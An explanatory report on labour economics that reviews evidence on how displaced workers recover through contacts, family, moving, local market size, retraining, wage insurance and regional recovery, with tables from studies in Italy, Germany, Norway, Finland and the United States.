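Savings allow displaced workers to search for longer. Contacts can shorten the search by telling them about vacancies, and moving can give them access to places with more jobs. Former coworkers and neighbours seem to help displaced workers find jobs sooner, but there is much less evidence that they help them find better-paid jobs. Some workers earned more after moving, mainly those who left the countryside for a city, while others earned less.

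### Counting former coworkers

The sociologist Mark Granovetter found that 56 percent of the professional, technical and managerial workers he studied near Boston had got their job through a personal contact. Of these, 69 percent knew the contact from work. This doesn't prove that contacts speed up recovery, because people with helpful contacts may also appeal more to employers for other reasons.

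Employment records allow a better test. They show who worked where in each month or year, so researchers can list everyone who shared a workplace with a displaced worker in the previous five years and check how many had a job when the worker lost theirs. Suppose Anna and Ben lose their jobs when the same plant closes, and each has 40 former coworkers from earlier jobs. If 32 of Anna's former coworkers and 20 of Ben's are employed, their contacts' employment rates are 80 and 50 percent. If Anna finds work first, the state of the plant or the economy cannot explain why, because she and Ben left the same plant at the same time.

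Cingano and Rosolia (2012), in *People I Know*, studied workers whose firms had closed in a small area of northern Italy. Unemployment was about 8 percent shorter for workers whose contacts' employment rate was one standard deviation higher. Their 2007 draft put the figure at 7 percent, or about three weeks. The reduction was about five weeks if the extra employed contacts had recently changed jobs, perhaps because they had just learned which firms were hiring. Contacts were less useful if they also knew many other displaced workers, who would have wanted the same job information.

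But skilled workers may often work at the same firms. If Anna and her former coworkers are all unusually skilled, they will find jobs easily even if they never speak to each other. Cingano and Rosolia dealt with this by adjusting for workers' earlier pay and employment. Glitz (2017), in *Coworker networks in the labour market*, went further and used layoffs among the contacts themselves. When another large employer cuts staff, some of a man's former coworkers may lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to his own ability.

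The sample was 10,916 German men whose workplaces closed in 1995 or 1996 in Hamburg, Cologne, Frankfurt or Munich. The calculation has three steps:

1. If 10 percentage points more of a man's contacts had gone through a mass layoff, his contacts' employment rate was 1.3 points lower when his own workplace closed.
2. His chance of having a job the following year was then about 1 point lower.
3. Dividing the fall in his own chance by the fall in his contacts' employment rate gives about 0.75. A contacts' employment rate 10 points higher therefore raised his chance of having a job by 7.5 points.

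About 72 percent of the men had a job the following year, so 7.5 points is a large effect. But it is uncertain, as the estimate in the 2013 version is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. When Glitz compared men from the same closed workplace without using the layoffs, the effect was only about half a point and could have been due to chance. In Italy, the same 10-point difference raised the chance of having a job after nine months by 1.8 points.

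Glitz suggests that the estimates from layoffs are larger partly because contacts who have just lost a job want any vacancy for themselves, while those who have retired or are on maternity leave can still tell others about it. The 7.5-point estimate may therefore apply mainly when contacts are also looking for work.

Two checks support the method. Layoffs among a man's contacts were unrelated to whether he had been employed years earlier, and his contacts' later layoffs had no clear link to his current employment. Both links should have appeared if the layoffs had merely reflected his own weaknesses as a worker.

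The effect disappeared by the second year after the closure, so contacts seem to have sped up a return to work that most of these men would have made anyway. Returning sooner still has some value, because time out of work can lower the next wage.

*Coworkers, Networks, and Job-Search Outcomes among Displaced Workers* (Saygin, Weber and Weynandt, 2021) found that displaced workers in Austria got jobs more easily if a high share of their former coworkers worked at expanding firms. Of the workers who left the same closing firm, those with a former coworker at another firm were twice as likely to get a job there as those without one. The coworker may have vouched for them or told them about the vacancy, but the records don't show which.

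### Neighbours

Most American studies lack such complete work histories, but they can use home addresses. Hellerstein, Kutzbach and Neumark (2019), in *Labor market networks and recovery from mass layoffs*, studied 9.2 million workers displaced in American mass layoffs from 2005 to 2012. They treated everyone living in the same census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, as a possible contact, and measured the strength of a worker's network as

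strength = (1/N) · Σ I(i) · H(i)/L(i)

where N is the number of adult neighbours and I(i) is 1 if neighbour i has a job and 0 otherwise. H(i) is the number of people that neighbour's employer hired in the quarter after the layoff, and L(i) is its number of staff at the start of that quarter. Suppose a tract has 1,000 adults. If 200 of them work for employers that hire 30 people for every 100 staff, 400 work for employers that hire nobody and the rest have no job, the strength is 200 × 0.30 / 1,000, or 0.06.

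Hellerstein and colleagues' measure of contacts leaves out neighbours whose employers hire nobody. They therefore assumed that contacts help only where employers are hiring, so their results cannot be evidence for that claim.

The researchers compared people who had lost jobs at the same firm, in the same county and quarter, but lived in different neighbourhoods. In 2005 to 2007, an increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of network strength raised the chance of having a job in the next quarter by 0.9 percentage points. It raised the chance of having a job at a neighbour's employer, which averaged 12 to 14 percent, by 1.5 points. Because the gain at neighbours' employers was larger than the overall gain, some of the workers hired there would probably have found a job elsewhere anyway.

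The effect of neighbourhood networks on having any job came almost entirely from workers who had earned less than $50,000 a year, about three quarters of the sample. For higher earners, a strong network influenced which employer hired them but had no clear effect on whether they were hired at all. Better-paid workers may have contacts spread over a wider area, in which case a measure that counts only neighbours would miss the people who help them most.

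By 2009, network strength had fallen by more than a third, because fewer neighbours had jobs and their employers were hiring less. But a given level of strength helped workers about as much in the recession as before it. Hellerstein and colleagues conclude that networks matched workers to vacancies just as well when vacancies were scarce.

Comparing colleagues from the same layoff does not remove every difference between them. People choose where to live, and someone in a neighbourhood full of employed people may have a car or a good school record that the data do not show. The researchers adjusted for age, race, earlier pay and many features of the neighbourhood, which raised the estimates for the years up to 2010. This makes it less likely that hidden differences explain the whole effect. Still, the Italian and German studies come closer to measuring actual contacts, because they have data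 on who worked with whom.

### Sooner, but rarely better paid

Having more employed contacts did not detectably raise the German men's starting wages. Hellerstein and colleagues did not report results for earnings, partly because their earlier work had found less consistent effects on wages than on staying in a job. In theory, contacts could raise pay if employers offer more to workers whose quality a current employee has vouched for. But contacts could also be linked to lower pay, because people may accept less to work with friends or may rely on contacts when they have few other ways to search. Other studies have found positive, negative and no effects on pay.

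Contacts' pay may matter more than how many of them have jobs. In the 2007 draft, Cingano and Rosolia found that the average contact's pay premium had little effect on how quickly Italian workers found a job. But a premium one standard deviation higher raised the worker's own weekly pay in the new job by about 2 percent, and the chance of still holding that job after a year by 2.5 percentage points. Well-placed contacts could therefore help some workers avoid losing a firm wage premium, although 2 percent is only a small part of the usual wage loss.

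Attila Gyetvai and a co-author found that workers in low-skill jobs gained most from former coworkers in their own narrowly defined occupation, while workers in high-skill jobs gained most from those in different occupations. In Germany, displaced men benefited more from former coworkers who had moved to another industry than from those still in the men's old industry, possibly because the movers knew of vacancies the men would not have heard about.

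### Parents nearby

Family can also help, with childcare, a spare room or an introduction to an employer. In a 2019 study, Patrick Coate, Pawel Krolikowski and Mike Zabek used an American survey that has followed the same families for decades. They found that young adults who lived in the same neighbourhood as their parents when they lost their job eventually earned as much as if they had kept it, while those who lived farther away had lasting earnings losses. The advantage was concentrated among young adults with children, and the children's grandmothers became less likely to have a paid job after the layoff. This suggests that the grandmothers were caring for the children while the parents looked for work or worked.

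People who stay near their parents differ from those who leave, so living nearby may not fully explain their recovery. But if the main difference were that more ambitious people leave home, the workers living farther away should have done better, and they did worse.

Norwegian data show a similar pattern. In *Job Loss and Regional Mobility*, Huttunen, Møen and Salvanes (2018) found that displaced workers who stayed in a region where they or their partner had parents lost less income than those who stayed in a region where neither had parents. The researchers take this as a sign that family helps people find work. But displaced workers who moved to be near their parents had much larger losses, which their reasons for moving help explain.

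### Who moves and what happens to their pay

Huttunen and colleagues studied workers in Norway aged 25 to 50 who lost their jobs in closures and large staff cuts between 1991 and 2001, and tracked them for seven years. They counted workers as having moved if, two years after the layoff, they lived in a different one of the country's 46 local labour markets, which had an average of about 68,500 people each. Only 2.7 percent of displaced men and 3.1 percent of displaced women had moved, compared with 1.7 percent of men and 1.8 percent of women who had not lost their jobs. After adjusting for differences between displaced and other workers, job loss raised the chance of moving by about 30 percent.

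The few who moved lost more than those who stayed:

| Loss compared with workers who were not displaced | Movers | Stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Men's earnings, second year | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| Men's earnings, seventh year | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Women's earnings, second year | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| Family income of men with a partner, second year | 7.0% | 1.6% |
| Family income of women with a partner, second year | 9.7% | 1.7% |

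All these losses are small compared with those in other countries. The researchers count unemployment benefit and sick pay as earnings, and Norway had fairly low unemployment in these years. The gap between movers and stayers is still surprising, because movers had earned more than stayers before the layoff. If people moved to find better work, they should have done at least as well as those who stayed. Their partners' gains do not make up the difference, since movers' family income also fell further than stayers'.

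Huttunen and colleagues argue that many people moved for reasons other than pay, and that they had less to lose by moving after the layoff. Suppose a technician in Oslo has long wanted to live near ageing parents in a small northern town, where the same work pays 10 percent less. Moving would mean giving up a good salary and years of seniority. A layoff takes those away anyway, so the technician moves. The technician's earnings fall, but the move still achieves its purpose of living near the parents.

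Several findings fit this explanation. Workers who moved to one of Norway's five largest urban regions did not lose significant earnings, while those who moved to rural regions lost a lot, especially if they came from a city. People who moved from rural to urban regions earned significantly more in the long run than they would have without the layoff. Those who moved to a region where they or their partner had parents lost more than those who moved elsewhere. Displaced movers were also more likely than other workers to divorce, and the men were more likely to move in with a new partner or have a child. Among women, earnings fell nearly as much for those who moved without losing a job, so the layoff was probably not the main reason for the drop.

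These comparisons describe how different groups of movers fared but do not measure the effect of moving. A rural worker who goes to a city may already have a job offer there, while one who goes home may have failed to find work. Huttunen and colleagues say that their results on movers are descriptive.

Evidence from Finland is more favourable to moving, though gains in pay took time there too. *Job Displacement, Inter-Regional Mobility and Long-Term Earnings*, which uses records from 1995 to 2014, found that losing a job raised the chance of moving by about 70 percent. Displaced workers who moved earned less at first than those who stayed, but the gap narrowed and men who moved eventually earned more. Movers of both sexes were also more likely to have a job, and this advantage lasted. In Norway, by contrast, movers were less likely than stayers to be back at work.

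The results may differ between the two countries because Finland had much higher unemployment in the 1990s, so more Finns may have moved because they needed a job and fewer to be near family. The timing of the measurement also matters, since a Finnish study that stopped after two or three years would have found that moving lowered men's pay.

### A move that people did not choose

People who move may differ from those who stay, which makes it hard to measure the effect of moving by comparing the two groups. In January 1973, a volcano erupted on the Icelandic island of Heimaey, and lava destroyed about a third of the houses in its only town. The lava's path determined which houses were destroyed, so the people who lost them were much like their neighbours. Emi Nakamura, Jósef Sigurdsson and Jón Steinsson used this natural experiment to study the effects of moving, and found that families who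 lost their houses were much more likely to leave the island for good.

People who were under 25 at the time and left because of the lava stayed in education much longer and earned far more over their lives. Those over 25 were slightly worse off. The town had been relatively rich, with a prosperous fishing industry, so the young people did not gain by escaping a poor place. The economists think many of them had talents that a fishing town could not use.

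The eruption destroyed homes, not jobs, so it provides little direct evidence about displaced workers. But most displaced workers are adults with established careers, and such adults gained nothing from moving after the eruption. If the same pattern holds after a layoff, a family that moves to a better labour market may gain mainly through its children, and a study of the parents' earnings would show a loss.

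### Larger labour markets

A worker who lives in a large labour market may not need to move. Enrico Moretti and Moises Yi (2024) used American records to compare workers whose firms had closed. They defined a market as one industry in one commuting zone, and compared larger and smaller markets within the same zone to rule out the general advantages of big cities. Workers in larger markets found jobs sooner and lost less in earnings, and fewer of them moved away. Their new jobs were also more likely to be in the same industry and to last over a year. Doubling the size of the market raised the chance of having a job after a year by about 1 percentage point for high school graduates and 1.6 points for college graduates.

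Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin (2012) found that displaced American workers in densely populated areas were less likely to change occupation or industry. This fits the evidence that people lose more when their new job doesn't use their old skills. In the wider workforce, however, young workers changed occupation and industry more often in dense areas, perhaps because they were still trying out different kinds of work. Density also predicted smaller losses in Sweden, although many other features of a place vary with density.

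An experienced worker's recovery may depend most on how much of the local economy can use their particular skills. Neffke, Otto and Hidalgo (2017), in *The mobility of displaced workers*, paired about 45,000 German men who lost their jobs in closures with similar men who did not. They sorted regions by the share of local jobs in the worker's old industry and by the share in related industries, which exchange at least three times as many workers with the old industry as expected by chance. For a baker, the old industry is baking, and a related one might be biscuit manufacturing.

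The table shows the effect of displacement relative to the paired workers. The benchmark is a region where both shares were in the lowest third.

| Effect of displacement | Both shares low | Old industry's share high | Related industries' share high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily earnings in the first year | −€38 | −€32 | −€42 |
| Without a job after one year | +41 points | +36 points | +42 points |
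| New job in another region | +36 points | +34 points | +31 points |
| New job in another industry | +74 points | +54 points | +80 points |

A large presence of their old industry in the region helped displaced men find work sooner and reduced their earnings losses. Most of the gain came from finding a job at all, because among men who found one straight away, wages fell only slightly less where the industry had a large presence. The results hardly changed when Neffke and colleagues allowed for workers' age and schooling and the size of the region.

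Related industries, by contrast, did not help men find work faster, and men in regions with many related jobs lost slightly more earnings. Fewer of them took a job in another region, and more changed industry. Neffke and colleagues suggest that these men settled for a nearby job that matched their experience a little less well.

The German figures for changing region are far higher than the Norwegian ones, partly because the German records show where a man's employer is, while the Norwegian records show where people live. A man in the German study who keeps his house and commutes to a job in the next region therefore counts as having changed region.

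All this evidence comes from closures of individual workplaces, when the rest of the local industry was usually still hiring. If one of a town's ten bakeries closes, its bakers can look for work at the other nine, but that helps little if people stop buying bread. This may be why concentration helped in Germany but was associated with larger predicted losses in Sweden, where many of the dominant industries were shrinking.

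### Ties that help and hold

The contacts and relatives who help displaced workers mostly live nearby, which also gives those workers a reason to stay. Norwegians with parents or siblings in the region were less likely to move, and job loss increased men's chance of moving by a smaller amount if they had family there. In Finland, social ties to a region and housing also made people less likely to leave. German men got more help from former coworkers who still worked in the same county than from those who had gone elsewhere. Leaving such contacts behind may be one reason Finnish movers earned less at first.

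This need not matter in a healthy local economy, where the worker can use the contacts and has little reason to leave. It matters more where employers have stopped hiring. If the hiring rate at neighbours' workplaces in the earlier example fell from 30 to 15 per 100 staff, the strength of the network would halve, from 0.06 to 0.03. The contacts would lead to fewer jobs, but the reasons to stay would be as strong as before, because the worker's parents would still live nearby and could still look after the children. This could help explain why import competition led so few American factory workers to leave the places it hit, although it is only one of several possible reasons.

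Staying near family may be a reasonable choice. If people willingly give up 5 percent of their pay to live near their parents, earnings losses overstate how much a layoff has harmed those who move home. But the same ties can hurt workers who would have done much better elsewhere, and economists cannot distinguish the two cases from earnings records.

This also makes it hard to predict what a moving grant would achieve. Norwegians who moved from rural areas to cities gained, but they had chosen to go because they thought it worthwhile. A grant would persuade other people to move, and they may have weaker prospects in the city or more to lose at home. It might help most where money is the only obstacle, such as for a young worker who has a job offer in a city but can't afford the deposit on a flat.

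## Retraining and wage insurance

Policymakers often recommend that displaced workers learn new skills if they cannot find jobs that use their old ones, but few workers do. Moore (2018), in *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses and Educational Investment Decisions*, linked Ohio pay records to enrolment at the state's public colleges. For every 100 workers caught in a mass layoff in the mid-2000s, no more than two enrolled within a year because of it. The records leave out private and out-of-state colleges, so the real number is probably somewhat higher. Workers from firms with high wage premiums responded most. Some enrolled before the layoff, apparently because they saw it coming.

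*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) lists fees, childcare and lost pay among the obstacles to retraining. People who get a federal training voucher must also choose among more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on how earlier students fared. Only about 5 percent of participants at the federal job centres, which operate under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, receive any training. The rest mostly get help looking for work.

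### Who trains, and what it costs them

Because so few people retrain, those who do are probably unusual. Suppose two machinists lose their jobs at the same plant, and one enrols on an electrician's course while the other immediately takes a warehouse job. If the electrician earns more five years later, the course may be the reason, or the electrician may have been more determined from the start. The bias can also run the other way, because people who can get a good job quickly have little reason to enrol, so trainees may be the ones with the worst prospects.

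Comparing trainees' pay after a course with their pay just before it tends to overstate the course's benefit. People often enrol just after a sudden fall in earnings, and part of that fall would have reversed without any training. Economists call this fall the Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter.

Earnings also dip while people study. Suppose a displaced worker studies full time for a year instead of taking a job that pays $30,000. If the course raises later earnings by 9 percent, or $2,700 a year, the worker needs about eleven years to make up the lost pay, before counting fees. That may suit a 40-year-old, but a 58-year-old would probably retire first. Someone who would have spent most of the year unemployed gives up much less. A study that follows trainees for only two or three years will mostly measure the earnings they lost while studying.

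### Courses and job centres

The 9 percent in this example comes from a 2005 paper that Moore cites. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who had earlier done the Pennsylvania study, used Washington State records to study displaced workers who went to community college. The equivalent of one academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. The gains were about 7 percent for older men and 10 percent for older women.

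The subject people studied mattered more than their age. A year of technical vocational courses, maths or science raised earnings by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while less technical courses raised them little or not at all. These estimates account for each person's usual pay, but people who choose maths may differ from people who choose other courses in ways that pay records do not capture. Even if the 9 percent estimate is right, a gain of that size would make up only a quarter to a half of the long-run losses researchers have found in American states.

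Federal records on people who go through the job centres are less encouraging. Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. Among participants with adequate records, 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. They scored each outcome from −1 to 1, with equal weight on changes in pay and in how routine the work was. A score of 0 meant no change, and the median was 0.01.

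Pay rose for some participants, mostly low earners, but it could have been recovering from an earlier dip. The scores also leave out people who had not found work, so the true results were probably worse. Participants in formal training did slightly better than the rest, and apprentices did best. But employers choose their apprentices, and the study had no comparison group. Apprenticeships made up only about 2 percent of this federally funded training in 2023–24.

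### Lenient and strict investigators

Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main federal programme for retraining displaced workers from 1974 to 2022, having begun in a smaller form in 1962. It helped people who lost their jobs to imports or because their employer moved production abroad. It paid for up to three years of training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. The median recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 in benefits. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* notes that researchers could not run a randomised trial because everyone who qualified was entitled to help.

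Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found a natural experiment instead. Workers, unions or employers had to petition the Department of Labor, where an investigator decided whether trade had caused the layoff. Supervisors handed out cases mainly according to who had room for more, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two similar groups of textile workers could therefore have different chances of help because of whose desk their petition reached. The calculation went like this:

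1. For each petition, work out what share of all the investigator's other cases ended in approval. Leaving out the petition itself keeps its own merits from affecting the score.
2. Compare petitions from the same industry, and allow for the investigator's experience with that industry, since some cases went to specialists.
3. Estimate how much leniency affected the decision. An investigator who approved 10 percentage points more cases raised a petition's chance of approval by about 6 points.
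4. Divide the difference in workers' later earnings by the difference in their chances of approval.

Hyman followed about 300,000 displaced workers in this way. In an ordinary comparison, workers with approved petitions earned about $960 less a year after the training period than workers whose petitions failed. In the comparison by leniency, approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from working more.

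The yearly advantage shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training usually lasted longer. Hyman attributes the decline to short courses that taught skills employers wanted only for a while. About 62 percent of trainees took occupational courses, and the jobs they most often trained for between 2001 and 2007 included computer operator, office clerk and transcribing-machine operator. But states with longer training may differ in other ways, and the advantage may also have shrunk because untrained workers caught up.

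Workers from counties with high unemployment gained almost twice as much as those from other counties. Approval made them about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Few displaced workers otherwise move, so training may have given some of them a reason to. These moves also suggest that they were not simply taking local jobs that other applicants would have gotten.

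The size of the gain calls for some caution. The $50,000 is an average over everyone whose petition succeeded, but an earlier evaluation estimated that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers used the programme. If the whole gain went to them, they gained more than $110,000 each on average, about four times their annual earnings before the layoff. That is a lot for two years of mostly vocational training. The estimate also applies to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could change the decision, and mostly to workers from stand-alone factories.

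That earlier evaluation was much less favourable. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research spent nine years on it for the Department of Labor. They compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits but had not joined the programme, and reported in 2012 that the programme had few benefits.

Timing explains some of the difference. The participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, and the evaluators followed them for four years. Those who trained for two or three years started looking for work in the worst recession in decades, while many of the matched claimants had found jobs before it began. The layoffs Hyman studied were spread over about two decades, and the workers' gains appeared only after the training ended. The 2012 evaluators also acknowledged that their two groups might have differed in ways the data did not record. Hyman's ordinary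 comparison shows how misleading such differences can be. The comparison based on leniency is the better guide to whether the programme helped, though how much it helped remains uncertain.

### Randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when workers choose whether to train, but few have focused on displaced workers. According to Moore, Howard Bloom found appreciable earnings gains in one such trial, in Texas in the 1980s, though the gains lasted longer for women than for men and exceeded the programme's cost only for women. Trials from that period followed people only briefly, often for a year.

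The national evaluation of the federal job centres, by Kenneth Fortson and co-authors (2017), randomly assigned low-income adults and laid-off workers to basic services alone, basic services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus funding for training. One-to-one help raised earnings, but the offer of training funds did not raise them further in the first 30 months. This result may understate the benefits of training, because people who studied for a year or two had little time left to benefit from it, and some people in the other groups found training elsewhere. But Jacobs and Canedy also cite evaluations over ten years in which federal retraining did not improve outcomes.

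Trials of sector-based programmes have had much better results. These programmes train people for jobs in one industry, such as health care or information technology, where local employers are hiring. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg (2022) reviewed several trials and found earnings gains ranging from a little over 10 percent to more than 30 percent. Much of the gain came from participants moving into better-paid occupations. The programmes taught skills that many employers recognise, and staff helped participants find work and deal with problems such as transport.

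The programmes also screened applicants for basic skills and motivation. Researchers then chose at random among those who passed, so the trials measure the effect of training on people who were ready for it. Most participants were low-wage workers trying to enter an industry for the first time, and few were long-serving employees who had lost a well-paid job. A 30-year-old cashier has much to gain from becoming a computer technician, but a 55-year-old steelworker who learns the same skills might still earn less than before.

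Sector-based training has the strongest evidence, but only for fairly young, low-paid people who pass the screening. For displaced workers, technical courses and longer training look most promising, though that evidence comes from records and natural experiments. Short or general courses, which many displaced workers get, have the weakest record.

### Insuring the wage

Training suits older workers least, because they have fewer years in which to recover the cost. A review of more than 200 evaluations by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found smaller gains for them from employment programmes of most kinds. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance therefore gave eligible workers aged 50 or over another option. They could take a lower-paid job without training and receive half of the pay cut for up to two years:

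income = new wage + ½ · (old wage − new wage)

The payments could not exceed $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.

Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 has an offer at $42,000 and hopes for one at $46,000. With wage insurance that covers half the lost wages, the two jobs bring in $46,000 and $48,000. Holding out for the better job now gains the worker $2,000 a year instead of $4,000, and both jobs bring in more than they would without the insurance. In theory, the worker should therefore search harder and accept an offer more readily. Unemployment benefits have the opposite effect. The risk of wage insurance is that people take poor jobs too quickly and are still in them when the payments end.

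*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studies 76,500 people laid off between 2009 and 2013. It compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which they became eligible for wage insurance. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50 and draws some people out of work, so the paper looks for the same jump at 50 among workers whose petitions had failed. Those workers could claim disability insurance but not wage insurance, so subtracting their jump leaves the effect of wage insurance. The table shows the jumps two years after the layoff, in percentage points.

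| Change at age 50 | Petition approved | Petition denied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | +8.8 | −7.7 | 16.5 |
| Earnings as a share of former earnings | +7.0 | −7.1 | 14.1 |

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect on employment had faded by the fourth year because ineligible workers eventually found jobs too. Over the four years, eligible workers earned about $18,260 more, excluding the insurance payments, which is 27 percent above the $68,630 earned by workers just under the minimum age.

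Most of the gain came from a faster return to work. Eligible workers' first spell out of work was about a quarter of a year shorter, and they did not appear to settle for worse jobs, since their starting pay was no lower and their new employers were of similar size and age. Hyman and colleagues think starting pay held up because two effects cancelled out. Workers accepted lower offers than they otherwise would have, but they also avoided the fall in pay offers that comes with a long time out of work. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry or county, although supporters had hoped that wage insurance would help people leave shrinking industries.

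Wage insurance did not fully restore displaced workers' employment and earnings. Four years after the layoff, only about 60 percent of the workers aged 47 to 53 had a job, and the group as a whole earned slightly over half its former pay.

The researchers estimate that the programme saved the government about $7,700 for each eligible worker. Payments averaged only about $2,970, because many eligible workers never claimed, and administration added $149, while extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits were worth $10,818. The programme still paid for itself when they used only the approved workers and left out the subtraction. Hyman's study of training under the same programme, by contrast, found that the extra taxes did not cover the cost.

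Slightly over half of the saving came from unemployment benefits, which lasted much longer under Trade Adjustment Assistance than the usual 26 weeks. Most American workers would stop receiving benefits sooner, so getting them back to work faster would save the government less. The main estimates also come from firms where many workers were likely to know about wage insurance. Including the other firms gave similar but weaker results.

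Earlier schemes elsewhere did less well. In a trial in five Canadian cities, wage insurance replaced 75 percent of the pay cut but had only modest effects. Participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and many could not. That deadline would have excluded more than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work, because they took longer. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

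Fewer than 0.3 percent of Americans making new unemployment claims were eligible for wage insurance, and employers did not know which applicants were. A scheme for everyone could change the wages employers offer, and some of the faster hiring might come from workers taking jobs that others would have filled.

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

Some of the people who trained as office clerks in the 2000s entered an occupation that is now highly exposed to AI. Most studies of training end before generative AI arrived, so they cannot show whether clerks can retrain successfully again. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, using records of federal training since 2012. An interview about the study (Harvard, 2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks as common high-exposure jobs among the trainees.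 Movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers had low exposure.

The researchers matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only help with job search. Trainees from more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter afterwards, roughly 15 percent of their earnings before training. The gain was about 25 percent smaller than for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, 29 percent less than exposed workers who trained for something more general. By the researchers' measure, workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could move into more AI-intensive jobs at higher pay.

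In Hyman and colleagues' updated version, the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from workers moving into less exposed work, and a smaller part came from new courses that teach people to work with AI.

These estimated gains may be too high. The sample includes only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the programme and all three after it, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then found no job. Three quarters is too short to show whether the gains last, and the gains in Hyman's earlier study had faded within ten years. Caseworkers decide who gets training and may favour the stronger candidates. Only 22 percent of the training records had complete occupation codes, though people with and without them looked similar.

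Gains from retraining were largest when employers were struggling to fill vacancies. The researchers suggest that a certificate helps most when firms must hire people they would normally pass over, so the same course might be worth much less during widespread layoffs. Before 2020, jobs rated highly exposed to AI were mostly ones that ordinary software could do, so only the latest results bear on generative AI.

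Jacobs and Canedy reached a gloomier conclusion from the same kind of federal records, partly because their scores cover everyone who used the job centres, few of whom received training, and measure how routine work is. Someone who leaves a warehouse for an office could move to work that is less routine but more exposed to AI.

The US Department of Labor encouraged states in August 2025 to spend workforce funds on AI skills and published an AI literacy framework in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Basic familiarity with AI may well help people get hired in many occupations. Training for a job that AI could largely do is riskier, and the exposed workers who gained most had trained for other kinds of work.

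### The end of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance is closed to newly displaced workers. Because its authorisation expired, the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to accept new petitions or decide pending ones since 1 July 2022. Workers covered by an approved petition who lost their jobs by the end of June 2022 can still use the programme and keep a lifetime right to training. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were awaiting a decision, according to the department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025).

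The United States closed its wage insurance scheme to new applicants two years before the best evidence in its favour appeared. The U.S. Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $28.8 million for what remains of the wider programme, compared with an appropriation of about $790 million in 2017. Only $500,000 of the request is for wage insurance, for which the Department gave states $23,300 in the 2025 fiscal year.

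Even when the programme was open, it did not cover workers who lost their jobs to new technology alone. Investigators had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, which was often difficult when a firm faced both. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026 would revive the programme and let a single worker file a petition.

A more recent proposal is not tied to trade. In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) as a safeguard against job losses from AI (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It would set national minimums for unemployment benefits and create pilot scholarships and "transition wages" for people who retrain. Income during training would ease the dip in earnings that keeps many displaced workers from enrolling, but the gains from training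 would still depend on which courses they took and whether employers were hiring.

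## Towns and regions that lost an industry

Training helps a displaced worker only if an employer within reach is hiring, and few people move after a layoff. When a town loses its main industry, its workers' recovery therefore depends largely on whether new jobs come to the town. The most consistent predictor of new jobs is the share of residents who already had a degree, because educated places gained more service jobs as their factories shrank. But most studies of places count jobs without following individual workers, so they can't show whether displaced workers got the new jobs. Autor and colleagues found that newcomers filled most of the new jobs in areas exposed to Chinese imports.

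### Former manufacturing centres in six countries

*The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) tracked total employment in 1,993 cities, including their commuter suburbs, from the year manufacturing employment peaked in each country until 2010. It defined manufacturing hubs as the third of cities in each country with the highest share of jobs in manufacturing at the peak. Hubs counted as recovered if their total employment grew at least as fast as the national average over that period, and 34 percent did.

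| Country | Peak year | Average job growth per decade, all cities | Hubs that recovered | Recovered among the top fifth by manufacturing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1990 | 1% | 47% | 36% |
| Italy | 1980 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Japan | 1990 | 4% | 33% | 38% |
| France | 1980 | 7% | 30% | 29% |
| Great Britain | 1970 | 4% | 28% | 18% |
| United States | 1970 | 20% | 17% | 6% |

Recovery here means that a hub's job growth kept up with the national average, not that the hub regained its old number of jobs. An American hub had to add about 20 percent more jobs every decade to count as recovered, while a West German hub had to add only about 1 percent. Toledo, Ohio, fell 13 percentage points a decade behind the American average, but on these figures it still grew by about 7 percent a decade. Gagliardi and colleagues prefer the relative measure because a city that grows at half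 the national rate probably has a weak labour market. However, the United States might not come last on an absolute measure.

The 34 percent is also less gloomy than it looks, because only about half of the hubs would have beaten the average even if the decline of manufacturing had done them no special harm. West Germany's 47 percent is close to that, but its hubs had only two decades to fall behind, compared with four in Britain and the United States. Some of the percentages are based on very few cities, and the 6 percent in the last row represents about two.

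### Cities with more graduates

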